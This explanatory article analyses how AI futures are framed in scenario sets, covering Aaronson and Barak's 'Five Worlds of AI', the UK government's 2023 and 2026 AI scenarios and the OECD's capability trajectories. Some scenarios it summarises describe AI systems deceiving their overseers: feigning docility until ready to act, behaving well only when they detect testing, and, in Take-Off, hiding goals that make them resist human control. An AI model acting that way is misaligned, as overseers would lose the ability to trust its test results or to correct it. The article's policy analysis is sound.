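# Optimistic and pessimistic framings of the future of AI, and the possibilities they leave out

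## What scenario axes are, and how to tell a judgement from a description

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do work that otherwise needs human thought, such as writing, planning or recognising images. In public debate, people tend to sort the possible futures of AI into good and bad ones. Optimists expect cures for diseases and material abundance, while pessimists expect mass unemployment, oppression or human extinction. The book chapter *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* traces these expectations to common tropes and narratives that predate the recent growth of AI.

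Governments, research institutes, forecasters and AI companies also publish more detailed accounts called scenarios. A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go. It is meant to explore possibilities or test plans, not necessarily to predict. Scenarios published together as part of one exercise form a scenario set.

A scenario axis is a factor that varies across a set of scenarios, with each end of its range defined. The ends can be judgements or descriptions. If the axis is whether AI goes well, its ends are judgements, and calling a future "good" doesn't tell readers what happens in it. Axes for who controls AI and how fast it spreads can have descriptions at their ends. For example, "two companies will control the best systems, and most firms will take twenty years to adopt them" describes a future and leaves readers to judge whether it is good.

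### What scenarios are for

The formal use of scenarios dates from the late 1950s. According to the European Environment Agency, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that studied military questions, assumed different states of the world to learn how competing weapons systems or strategies would perform in them. Herman Kahn, who introduced the method at RAND, later applied it to social forecasting and public policy. Varum and Melo, in *Directions in Scenario Planning Literature*, note that writers often call Kahn the father of scenario planning.

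The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took up Kahn's approach around 1970, and Wack (1985) gives a first-hand account in *Scenarios*. Pierre Wack, an economist then at Shell's French subsidiary, chose two uncertainties that mattered to the business: how much natural gas would be available, and whether France would liberalise an oil regime that favoured its national companies. Two possibilities for each gave four scenarios, which Wack drew as a two-by-two grid. Neither axis had an end that was better for everyone. Plentiful gas would compete with Shell's oil but benefit people who bought fuel. Liberalisation would help Shell, whose market share the regime restricted, but hurt the national companies.

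Peter Schwartz, Wack's successor at Shell, popularised the grid in a 1991 book. The grid became so common that Bishop, Hines and Collins complained in *The current state of scenario development* (2007) that most practitioners did not know it was only one of more than two dozen techniques.

Wack soon found the French grid too simple. Combining obvious uncertainties gave Shell only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". For the 1972 scenarios, the planners therefore studied the interests of oil producers, consumers and companies, and worked out what each future would require. They called the scenario in which oil remained plentiful "three miracles", after its three conditions. Geologists would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once. Producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers. And because there would be no spare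 capacity, there would have to be no wars, accidents or surges in demand. Managers who hoped for cheap oil could now check these conditions.

The standard advice against sets of a best, a worst and a middle case comes from the same experience. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a journal article on Wack's lessons, warns that managers who see one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario will split the difference, and that those who see three scenarios along a single dimension will pick the middle one as the most likely. Either way they return to a single forecast, which the scenarios were supposed to replace. Wack wanted scenarios to describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world".

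Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021), in *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, are stricter still. They do not count the high, medium and low versions of a forecast as scenarios, because a forecaster produces these by changing one parameter, such as the inflation rate, and rerunning the same model. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, a practical guide, warns that marking the ends of an axis "yes" and "no" can easily lead to good, bad and status quo scenarios. It recommends describing each end in three or four short phrases that make the ends different in kind. All of this advice rests on practitioners' experience, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it fits the method's original purpose. Planners who want to learn how a strategy performs in a given world gain little from a scenario that already contains the result.

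### A test in two steps

Valence is whether an outcome is good or bad, in someone's judgement and for someone. A valence-coded axis has ends that are better and worse by definition, so that naming the position already gives the verdict. A structural axis has ends that describe how the world is arranged, and it leaves open which end is better. Two questions help to tell them apart:

1. Can a writer describe both ends without a word of praise or blame?
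2. Could informed people reasonably prefer either end?

If the answer to both is yes, the axis is structural.

The axis "AI goes well or badly" is valence-coded. Only the judgements "well" and "badly" distinguish its two ends, so a reader who knows where a scenario falls on it still does not know who owns the systems, what they can do or how many people use them.

"One developer or many" passes both tests. A writer can state that one organisation builds the most capable systems, or that thirty do. People who fear monopoly or dictatorship will prefer thirty, while those who fear a careless race between rivals, or who expect criminals to obtain powerful systems more easily from thirty suppliers, may prefer one. The axis concerns the concentration of power, meaning how few actors control the most capable AI or the gains and influence that come from it.

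"Systems act as intended or malfunction" is a mixed case. It passes on wording, because engineers can compare what the operators wanted with what the system did, but it fails on preference, because hardly anyone would choose malfunction. The axis concerns controllability, meaning whether AI systems act as their operators intend and whether people can correct or stop them. A scenario writer can still use it even though one end is worse, because the uncertainty is real and the consequences may be large. But the axis doesn't settle whether an outcome is good, since a surveillance system that works perfectly for a dictator also acts as intended.

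Mixed axes are easy to produce by accident. *The Futures Toolkit*, the British government's guide to such methods, tells participants that the ends of an axis are "not necessarily positive or negative" and warns them not to give a pleasant name to the scenario they prefer. Yet its main example, a project on how British society might change on the way to net zero emissions, has one axis from low to high social cohesion and trust, and another from low to high growth and technical progress. Most people would prefer the high end of both. *Scenarios* (2024), a worksheet that accompanies the guide, has a sample axis from a short pandemic with decisive responses to a long one with disorganised responses. This axis also fails on wording, because "disorganised" is a word of blame.

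Whether an outcome is preferable also depends on whose interests count. If AI halves the price of translation, customers gain and translators lose, though the fact is the same for both. The toolkit accounts for this in another technique, which uses four standard storylines developed by the futures researcher Jim Dator: continued growth, collapse, a disciplined society and transformation. Participants must look for winners and losers in each, including collapse.

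Some scenarios include judgements on purpose. Bishop and colleagues describe a typology that separates predictive scenarios (what will happen?), exploratory ones (what can happen?) and normative ones (how can a specific target be reached?). The writer of a normative scenario has to say what is desirable, so labelling one end of an axis as good or bad is acceptable there. It becomes a problem when writers present a set of scenarios as exploratory but build a judgement into its axes.

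### "Five Worlds of AI"

*Five Worlds of AI*, an April 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, describes a well-known set of AI futures that illustrates both kinds of axis. Its format comes from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, whose five worlds correspond to possible answers to open questions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, a short summary on the forum LessWrong, presents the AI worlds as a tree. The first fork is whether AI fizzles. If it doesn't, the second is whether civilisation recognisably continues, and each branch of that fork divides into two worlds.

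| World | Does AI progress fizzle? | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | How life turns out |
| - | - | - | - |
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Not a separate fork | Limited effects, good and bad |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Better on the whole |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | Markedly worse |
| Singularia | No | No | Abundance under benevolent AI |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | Human extinction |

The opening fork is close to structural. It concerns what AI systems can do, and informed people may hope for either answer. The fork about civilisation is also open, since the authors allow that a civilisation that changes beyond recognition can end in utopia or extinction. The final division is different. Wack's planners asked what would have to be true for oil to stay plentiful, and a reader can similarly ask which facts would have to differ within each pair.

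In Futurama, AI does many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost but remains a tool, and its effects are on the scale of the industrial revolution. Aaronson and Barak call the technical assumptions of AI-Dystopia "similar", but they give it different results. In Futurama, AI helps to reduce poverty and gives more people access to food, health care and education. In AI-Dystopia, it extends surveillance, destroys jobs while enriching a tiny elite, entrenches inequality and removes people's ability to refuse or subvert orders. Most of these are consequences, and explaining them requires knowing who owns the AI systems, who receives the income from them and what the law lets governments do with them.

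The paper's closing passage on regulation partly identifies the axis that its descriptions of the two worlds leave unstated. It says that avoiding AI-Dystopia requires anti-trust and open-science rules, so that power does not collect in a few corporations or governments. The unstated axis is therefore concentration of power. The same passage also favours keeping the most advanced systems away from "bad actors", which is a reason to limit access. Concentration of power does not line up neatly with the names of the two worlds. A few firms could control AI while taxes on their profits reduce poverty. Control could also be widely spread, with thousands of employers and local police forces each running cheap surveillance.

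Singularia and Paperclipalypse share a much higher level of capability, at which AIs improve themselves at an increasing pace and no longer need human data or hardware. In Singularia, the AIs treat people as benevolent gods would. In Paperclipalypse, named after an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, they are hostile or indifferent and humanity dies out. The authors state this difference in what the AIs want but do not settle what would cause it. The benevolence in Singularia may come from careful design or may be a by-product of the AIs' human origins. The AIs in Paperclipalypse may have acquired a strong and strangely specific goal from the optimisation procedure that produced them, but nothing in Singularia rules out the same origin.

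Some of the missing argument appears in the comments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who calls for a worldwide halt to advanced AI, objected that the goal need not be specific. A system could have thousands of desires, most of them easy to satisfy. If the rest required using up all the nearby galaxies, and none of its desires required human happiness, the result would be the same for people. Barak replied that humans have learned to conserve species and resources, partly because they cannot foresee what they will need, and that even a very intelligent AI would face the same uncertainty. They disagree about how training shapes a system's goals and how that system would treat an unpredictable future. Either question could serve as an axis, with a describable answer at each end.

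Without such facts, the set is hard to use for decisions. Aaronson and Barak suggest that regulation would be unnecessary on the way to Singularia, except perhaps to speed things up, and that anything short of the most drastic measures might be futile against Paperclipalypse. The two scenarios therefore imply opposite policies for a government that knows only that self-improving AI is coming, which is the difficulty Wack had with the French grid. The government couldn't simply wait for evidence either, because the AIs in Paperclipalypse may pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to act, so for a time that world could look like Futurama.

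The authors do not present their list as exhaustive. They set out to describe extreme cases and make assumptions explicit, and they accept that some people could call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would belong, Aaronson answered that it could be Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on how one regards life as a cyborg. Another commenter, Isaac Grosof, would draw the line between Singularia and Paperclipalypse differently, counting a future full of joyful and interesting lives as good whether or not the beings who live them are human.

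Forecasters have since used these labels as categories. In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a question on a forecasting website, 245 forecasters together gave Futurama 29.9% and AI-Dystopia 26.3% as of August 2025. The group therefore thought it somewhat more likely than not (56.2%) that AI would transform society without ending civilisation as people know it. The near-even split between the two labels is harder to interpret, because it may reflect different expectations about power and income or different standards for calling a society good. The question is due to be resolved on 1 January 2050, and whoever resolves it may have to choose between two descriptions of the same facts.

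### Counting the combinations

A combination specifies a position on every axis. Suppose there are three axes: progress in capability is fast or slow, diffusion (the spread of AI into actual use) is fast or slow, and control is concentrated or dispersed. Fast progress, slow diffusion and concentrated control is one of eight combinations. Each further two-ended axis doubles the number, so *n* axes give 2ⁿ combinations. Five axes give 32, while a split into good and bad gives only two possibilities, however many facts the judgement is based on.

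The verdict is better understood as a mark that someone places on each combination than as another axis. With eight combinations and two possible marks for each, there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to mark the whole list. Two people can therefore agree on every fact in all eight worlds and still disagree about which are good. Someone who hears only that "AI went well" learns that the world is among those the speaker marked as good, but the speaker may have marked one combination that way or seven.

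Grids with two axes also leave out many possibilities. *The Futures Toolkit* advises workshops to start with at least ten important uncertainties. If each of the ten has two ends, there are 1,024 combinations, and a grid that fixes only two uncertainties has 256 combinations in each quadrant. Planners can reduce this number by grouping several uncertainties under one axis, as the net zero project did when it placed shared ownership, business support for emissions targets and trust in government at the same end, but this assumes that the grouped uncertainties rise and fall together.

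Judgements can tie factors together in the same way. *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Costa and Aparicio, 2025) bases its scenarios on three dimensions: education, renewable energy and financial markets. Two extremes on each would give eight combinations, but the paper has four scenarios, called Optimistic Future, Technological Stagnation, Sustainability Focus and Economic Downturn. The optimistic one combines rapid technological progress with good outcomes on all three dimensions. No separate scenario covers, for example, rapid progress with an unstable financial system.

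Morphological analysis is a way to find such omissions. The analyst lists every combination of the axes' values and removes those that contradict themselves. In the toolkit's version, participants compare the ends of different axes two at a time and mark the pairs that could not occur together. Ten two-ended axes require 180 such comparisons, far fewer than the 1,024 full combinations. A single impossible pair rules out a quarter of the combinations, so with the three AI axes it would reduce eight to six.

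Planners don't need to write up everything that survives. Wack thought a set should never contain more than four scenarios, and saw little value in crossing many variables and then studying scores of outcomes. But Wack also judged a finished set by what it left out, and a planner can identify those omissions more reliably with the full list at hand.

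## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which also publishes *The Futures Toolkit*, used morphological analysis to build five AI scenarios for 2030. It replaced them with five new ones in June 2026. In both sets, every scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis, so readers can check which conditions vary separately and which always change together.

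GO-Science developed the earlier set quickly, for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The full account, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024 but did not appear until April 2025, by which time the technology had advanced. The report on the new set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), cites measurements by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimates that the length of the software tasks leading models complete without help about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

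Both sets are meant to help officials test a planned policy by imagining it in each of the five worlds and looking for where it fails. GO-Science does not present the scenarios as predictions, gives no probabilities for them, and expects the real future to contain elements of several.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The 2023 exercise drew on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government, and went as follows:

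1. Researchers and workshop participants identified 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five large ones: capability, access (who owns AI systems and who can use them), safety, level of use, and global cooperation.
2. For each of the five they described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.
3. They tested each end against every end of the other axes and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained.
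4. Experts voted on the 13 to help GO-Science find five that were diverse and interesting enough.
5. Writers turned the five into full narratives and allowed positions between the extremes.

The experts had 40 pairs of ends to compare, and each rejected pair would remove eight combinations. If they worked strictly by pairs, they must have rejected at least three pairs to get from 32 combinations to 13.

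Neither report lists the 13 candidate scenarios or the pairs that the experts rejected. Readers therefore cannot tell why no scenario in the 2023 set combines widely available AI with good safety. The experts may have judged that combination incoherent, which is a claim about how the world works. Or they may have accepted it as coherent but voted for scenarios they found more interesting, since only five of the 13 could be chosen.

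### The 2023 scenarios

| Scenario (2023) | Capability | Access | Safety | Level of use | Global cooperation |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The access scale runs from 1, where a few large companies control advanced AI, to 5, where many developers and users can obtain and run it.

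Access to AI is open in two of the scenarios. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open source developers combine several narrow systems into agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Academics use the agents to discover vaccines and energy storage materials, while others use them to attack infrastructure and public services. By 2030, intelligence services know of terrorist groups developing biological weapons. AI "Wild West" has less capable systems from many suppliers, some of them in authoritarian states. New digital businesses flourish, but fraud, voice cloning and the theft of trade secrets also increase.

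Large technology companies control the leading systems in the remaining scenarios. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, narrow, reliable systems automate work in accounting, IT and transport, and the public turns against them as unemployment and poverty rise. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a company launches a system it presents as AGI, which GO-Science defines as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. The economy grows and some employers shorten the working week, but evaluators cannot tell whether the system behaves well in tests only because it recognises that it is being tested. In AI Disappoints, systems remain inaccurate, investors move to fusion energy and quantum computing, and most jobs stay the same.

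The scores do not measure how good each scenario is overall. AI Disrupts the Workforce has the highest safety score in the set, but accountants fare badly in it. Systems that do exactly what their operators want can cause mass unemployment if the operators want to employ fewer people.

### The 2026 scenarios

GO-Science worked on the 2026 set with the government's AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They kept the earlier uncertainties but made labour displacement a separate axis, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. They also changed safety to "security" and access to "distribution and model access". Six two-ended axes would give 64 combinations, but GO-Science describes no new round of elimination or voting. It rewrote the scenarios from new evidence and tested them in expert workshops and peer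 review.

| Scenario (2026) | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
| - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the narratives' headings. Some of GO-Science's chart descriptions differ from the headings by about a point, and an annex lists Slow Burn's distribution score as 2 instead of 3.

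The scenarios follow three paths for AI capability up to 2030. If progress slows (a score of 1), AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by then. If progress continues (3), AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off (5), AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both follow the slow path. In Slow Burn, organisations give AI little autonomy because of legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly match the best proprietary ones. Businesses adapt them at little cost and become considerably more productive. Criminals and hostile states also use them to run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of a system altogether.

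Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy share the middle path, and GO-Science describes their AI systems in almost identical words, but the results differ greatly. In Augmented Growth, several US companies lead the field. Shortages of computing power, along with legal and social expectations, keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff drastically. Real wages grow and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two US companies hold nearly all the market. Most firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels, consumers spend less, and most of the profits go abroad.

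Futurama and AI-Dystopia, in Aaronson and Barak's list, also combine similar technology with opposite results. Unlike their list, GO-Science names conditions that could explain the results, such as the number of leading developers, the supply of computing power and employers' choices. But its two scenarios differ on five of the six axes at once, so an official cannot learn from them whether more competition between developers would by itself protect jobs.

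In Take-Off, AI automates AI research and progress accelerates. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best system, China is close behind, and both neglect safety because of the race. The system acquired goals during training that lead it to resist human control. It conceals these goals and now controls critical systems. Unemployment is above recession levels, but the economy grows rapidly because people who own assets spend and invest more. In Transformation Economy, which also has mass unemployment, weak consumer spending cancels almost all of the growth that AI would otherwise bring. Growth in the 2026 set therefore depends on who receives the income from AI and what they do with it, which the adoption and displacement scores do not determine.

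The same score means different things in the two sets. In 2026 GO-Science defined 1 and 5 as the limits of what is plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. For example, AI writes nearly all code in Slow Burn but struggles with multi-step tasks in AI Disappoints, although the two scenarios have the same capability score.

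### Which axes leave the verdict open

Applied to the 2026 axes, the two-step test gives these results:

| Axis (2026) | Score of 1 | Score of 5 | Neutral wording? | Could people prefer either end? |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Capability | Progress slows, and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | Progress accelerates, and AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution | A few companies and countries lead, open models lag, and access is expensive | Many compete, open models keep up, and access is cheap | Mostly | Yes |
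| Security | Systems often evade control, and misuse is severe | Systems act as intended, and misuse is rarer | Yes | Hardly |
| Adoption | Regular use in some sectors, with little autonomy for AI | Use throughout the economy, with wide autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly assists workers | AI mainly replaces workers | Yes | Disputed |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry brings fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry persists, but states agree on standards | Yes | Hardly |

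Capability, distribution and adoption are structural axes. GO-Science listed the pace of change and the openness of AI among the issues on which people disagree about the best future. Faster development should bring benefits sooner, but many people want slower development to give regulators time to catch up. Open models could speed up innovation and weaken monopolies, but anyone could adapt a powerful one for any purpose.

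The distribution axis is still flawed because it combines the number of leading developers with the price of access, and these can diverge. Transformation Economy has the lowest score because two companies dominate, but AI is affordable there for most uses, so a reader who knew only the score would wrongly expect high prices.

Labour displacement is harder to classify. Most workers would rather have AI's help than lose their jobs to it, but some would welcome less work if they kept their income, as employees do at companies that shorten the working week in the Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scenario. The 2026 scenarios largely exclude that outcome because they assume that no large redistribution of income, such as a universal basic income, changes the course of events. Without such redistribution, most people who lose their jobs also lose income.

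Security and cooperation are mixed cases, since few people would choose uncontrollable systems or international conflict. The security axis also combines controllability with criminal misuse, although either can be a problem without the other. The 2023 "Wild West" scenario scores only 2 for safety, mainly because people misuse AI, even though mainstream companies have fairly effective safety systems. An official who sees only that score cannot tell whether to regulate developers or give the police more resources.

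The largest improvement is to the axis for use. At the high end of the 2023 version, businesses made attractive products and disclosed the AI in them, governments consulted the public, and people felt positive about the result. At the low end, businesses hid the AI in their products, governments ignored public views, and people disliked the technology. Anyone would prefer the high end, and the axis could not represent AI that almost everyone uses without knowing it or liking it. The 2026 version, renamed adoption, covers only how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it. The Transformation Economy scenario can therefore combine the top score for adoption with large protests against AI.

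### What the scores tie together

In the 2023 table, both scenarios with open access have low safety scores (1 and 2), and all three with concentrated control have high ones (4 or 5). The correlation between access and safety is about −0.94, where −1 would mean that safety falls in exact proportion as access rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. This doesn't show that access and safety are related this way in the real world, because there are only five scenarios and experts picked them for variety. But it does limit what officials can test, because no scenario has AI that is open and safe, or concentrated and unsafe.

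The experts' reasoning explains part of the pattern. GO-Science published examples of the outcomes that the experts thought fitted together best. These examples pair open access with poor safety, because authorities find it harder to monitor systems that anyone can run, although some experts argued that open systems also let more people search for faults. No example pairs concentrated control with good safety. High capability appears both with concentrated control, because only large firms can afford the computing power, and with poor safety, because safety measures lag behind. These two links suggest a world of powerful, concentrated and unsafe AI, which the 2023 scenarios do not include.

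Take-Off fills this gap in the 2026 set, with 2 for distribution and 1 for security. It is also the main reason the correlation between those columns is only about −0.18. Across the other four scenarios, the correlation is about −0.65.

Take-Off developed out of Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, but its safety score is 1 rather than 4. According to GO-Science, the change reflects the scenario's themes more accurately and brings in material from Unpredictable Advanced AI. People in the two worlds would still see similar things. In the 2023 scenario, the system passes all the agreed checks, though some researchers suspect it could evade them. In the 2026 scenario, incidents seem isolated and fixes seem to work because the system is deceiving its operators. Whoever writes a scenario can score a system's hidden goals, but a government in either world would have to act on the test results. Neither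 set of scenarios has an axis for how well people can tell safe systems from unsafe ones, although GO-Science treats this ability as part of safety.

Take-Off is the only 2026 scenario in which AI reaches the highest capability level, and it has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation. The set therefore gives officials no scenario in which AI reaches that level and remains under control. It also has none in which the danger brings rival states together, though GO-Science accepts that very capable AI could do this.

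GO-Science also lost the combination of high capability and low adoption when it merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off. Unpredictable Advanced AI had scored 5 for capability and 2 for adoption, since the most powerful agents were new and large organisations were wary of them. After the merger, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more had an adoption score of at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges that the scenarios generally assume better AI leads to more use, but that highly capable AI could coexist with low adoption if developers restrict access or if laws, organisations and culture limit its use. Fewer people might then lose their jobs. With only around one in four firms using AI in 2026, this is a serious possibility, and none of the remaining scenarios covers it.

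The separate axis for labour displacement, by contrast, made it possible to show high adoption (4) with low displacement (2), as in Augmented Growth. The 2023 axes could not represent this combination because they included effects on jobs as part of use.

Both reports state in their glossaries that axes should be independent, yet both describe how the axes influence one another. These statements are consistent if independence means only that an analyst can set each axis separately. But five scenarios are too few to vary each axis separately. Even if the effects simply add together, a designed experiment needs at least seven trials to separate the effects of six factors.

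Departments that adapt the scenarios can narrow the range further. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability and tested its policies only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This is a sensible way to study the pressures of advanced AI, but none of the three scenarios scores above 3 for distribution or below 4 for adoption. The department therefore did not test its policies against a future in which the health service struggles to get its staff to use very capable AI.

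### Choosing challenging worlds

GO-Science also made judgements when it chose the 2023 scenarios, deliberately leaving out any that were "largely benign or favourable". Officials needed to test new policies against the scenarios, so the scenarios could not already include new policies by the British government. Most of the experts thought that governments would have to act for AI to bring its benefits without serious harm, so a world without such action would have serious problems. GO-Science also wanted scenarios that would make officials uncomfortable and move them beyond business as usual.

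This is a reasonable design for a stress test, because officials need scenarios with mass fraud or sudden unemployment to learn whether a plan would survive them. GO-Science also called better futures plausible, described their possible benefits in a separate section, and listed opportunities for every scenario.

It is less clear that a lack of new British policy rules out a favourable world. GO-Science warned against overstating the influence of any single government, and noted that capability and market structure are largely global. Other governments or the companies themselves could bring about a good outcome while Britain did nothing new. Without favourable worlds in the set, policymakers also cannot use it to see when a policy is unnecessary. Strict limits on AI might help in all five of the 2023 scenarios but be a serious mistake in a sixth, where firms had already solved the problem.

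GO-Science concluded that more global cooperation would help in every scenario, and recommended it as a step governments would be unlikely to regret. That may well be right, but no 2023 scenario has a cooperation score above 3, so officials could not compare the scenarios with a highly cooperative one or look for problems that cooperation might bring.

In 2026 GO-Science added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It kept the rule against new British policy, so the rule alone does not exclude a largely favourable world. But the scenario stretches the rule, because its safety standards come from an agreement among allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. It is hard to see how Britain could join such an agreement without making policy.

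In Augmented Growth, many workers lose skills and cannot cope when systems fail, electricity grids and data centres fall behind demand, and states suspect one another of breaking the safety standards. Yet it has the highest scores for security and cooperation, the two axes on which one end is clearly better, and the second-lowest score for displacement. GO-Science balanced the set by adding a scenario that combines several good conditions. It could instead have spread them across the set, for example by giving Transformation Economy strong cooperation or Augmented Growth weak security.

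The new names are more neutral than the old ones. "AI Disappoints" and "Wild West" express judgements, while "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" mostly do not. The chart descriptions still contain some judgement. They treat the scores as performance and call Slow Burn "weak" in labour displacement, although this means that few people lose their jobs. The instructions for users are more careful. Officials are instructed to consider which scenario is best for Britain or for their own objective, and whether people in other parts of the world would prefer a different one. They therefore judge the scenarios after reading the descriptions, and can reach different conclusions.

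### Public reactions to the 2023 set

GO-Science also wanted to know how members of the public would judge the 2023 scenarios. It and a government centre for data ethics commissioned the research company Thinks to hold workshops with 32 people in three locations. Each person attended one session in person and one online. Participants ranked four factors (safety, capability, use and constraints), discussed summaries of the five scenarios, and then considered who should deal with the risks.

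The participants put safety first, and could imagine risks more easily than they could grasp or value benefits. They worried mainly about unemployment, crime, inequality and the loss of skills and human contact, and the benefits that appealed to them included medical progress. They liked the AI Disappoints scenario best. One participant explained that in this world "society is still here, and jobs are still here". AI disappoints mainly investors and businesses there, and several participants were willing to accept some wasted money in exchange for less danger.

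These findings are weak evidence that people in general find harm easier to picture. GO-Science said that the scenarios emphasised risks by design, which probably influenced the discussion. It also said that it had run the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked. The facilitators told participants about the emphasis on risk and reminded them of it, but that may not have removed its effect. However, participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario, so the design cannot fully explain the findings.

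Another problem with the ranking of safety is that Thinks defined a safer system for the participants as one that is more reliable, better understood and appropriately used. Hardly anyone would argue against that, whereas more capability or wider use could be good or bad depending on the circumstances. The factors also left out who owns AI. "Constraints" replaced the access axis and covered regulation and limits on data and computing power. Participants raised ownership anyway, and expected business owners and developers to gain more than the general public.

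A fairer test would show one group the 2023 scenarios and a similar group a set with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable scenarios. If both groups still described the harms more readily, the choice of scenarios could not be the cause. GO-Science reports no public workshops for the 2026 set, so it is unknown whether adding Augmented Growth would have made the benefits easier to picture.

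## Speed of progress and speed of spread: the OECD and "AI as Normal Technology"

GO-Science's 2026 scenarios generally assume that people will use AI more as it improves. Two other publications help to examine that assumption by each focusing on one part of it. A paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, describes four speeds at which AI capability might grow. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's effects depend on how fast it spreads, and that it will spread slowly however fast capability grows.

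### Four rates of progress

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe the OECD's four scenarios: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. They drew on published research, trend data and interviews with nine technical experts, using information available up to October 2025.

The scenarios describe AI using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales from 1 to 5 that compare AI with people. A 5 means roughly human level. The OECD rated the leading systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on every scale. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

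| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
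| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition is a system's ability to check its own reasoning and judge how confident it should be. Robotic intelligence is the ability to act independently in a natural environment.

The scenarios also differ in how much help AI needs from people. In Progress Stalls, AI quickly does work that takes people hours, but users must write detailed prompts and check the results. In Progress Slows, it handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, but struggles to learn new skills after its release. In Progress Continues, people set the goals and limits, and AI completes month-long professional projects on a computer. In Progress Accelerates, it pursues broad strategic goals and revises them when circumstances change, although robots still lag behind people in most physical jobs.

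Each scenario has a historical parallel. The speed of passenger aircraft rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. The discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easiest ones. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an accelerating rate. These parallels show how a technology can stall or speed up, without implying that either is desirable.

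The four main scenarios assume that AI's strengths and weaknesses keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Eight variants relax this assumption. In Forgetful AI, for example, systems become creative and good at checking themselves but cannot retain what they learn on the job. AGI is a variant of Progress Accelerates with a score of 5 on all nine scales. This definition is stricter than GO-Science's because it includes physical skills.

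Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the scenarios or variants, and they assign no probabilities. The experts mostly expected performance levels that matched Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but they all considered a wide range plausible. Some thought superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks, was plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

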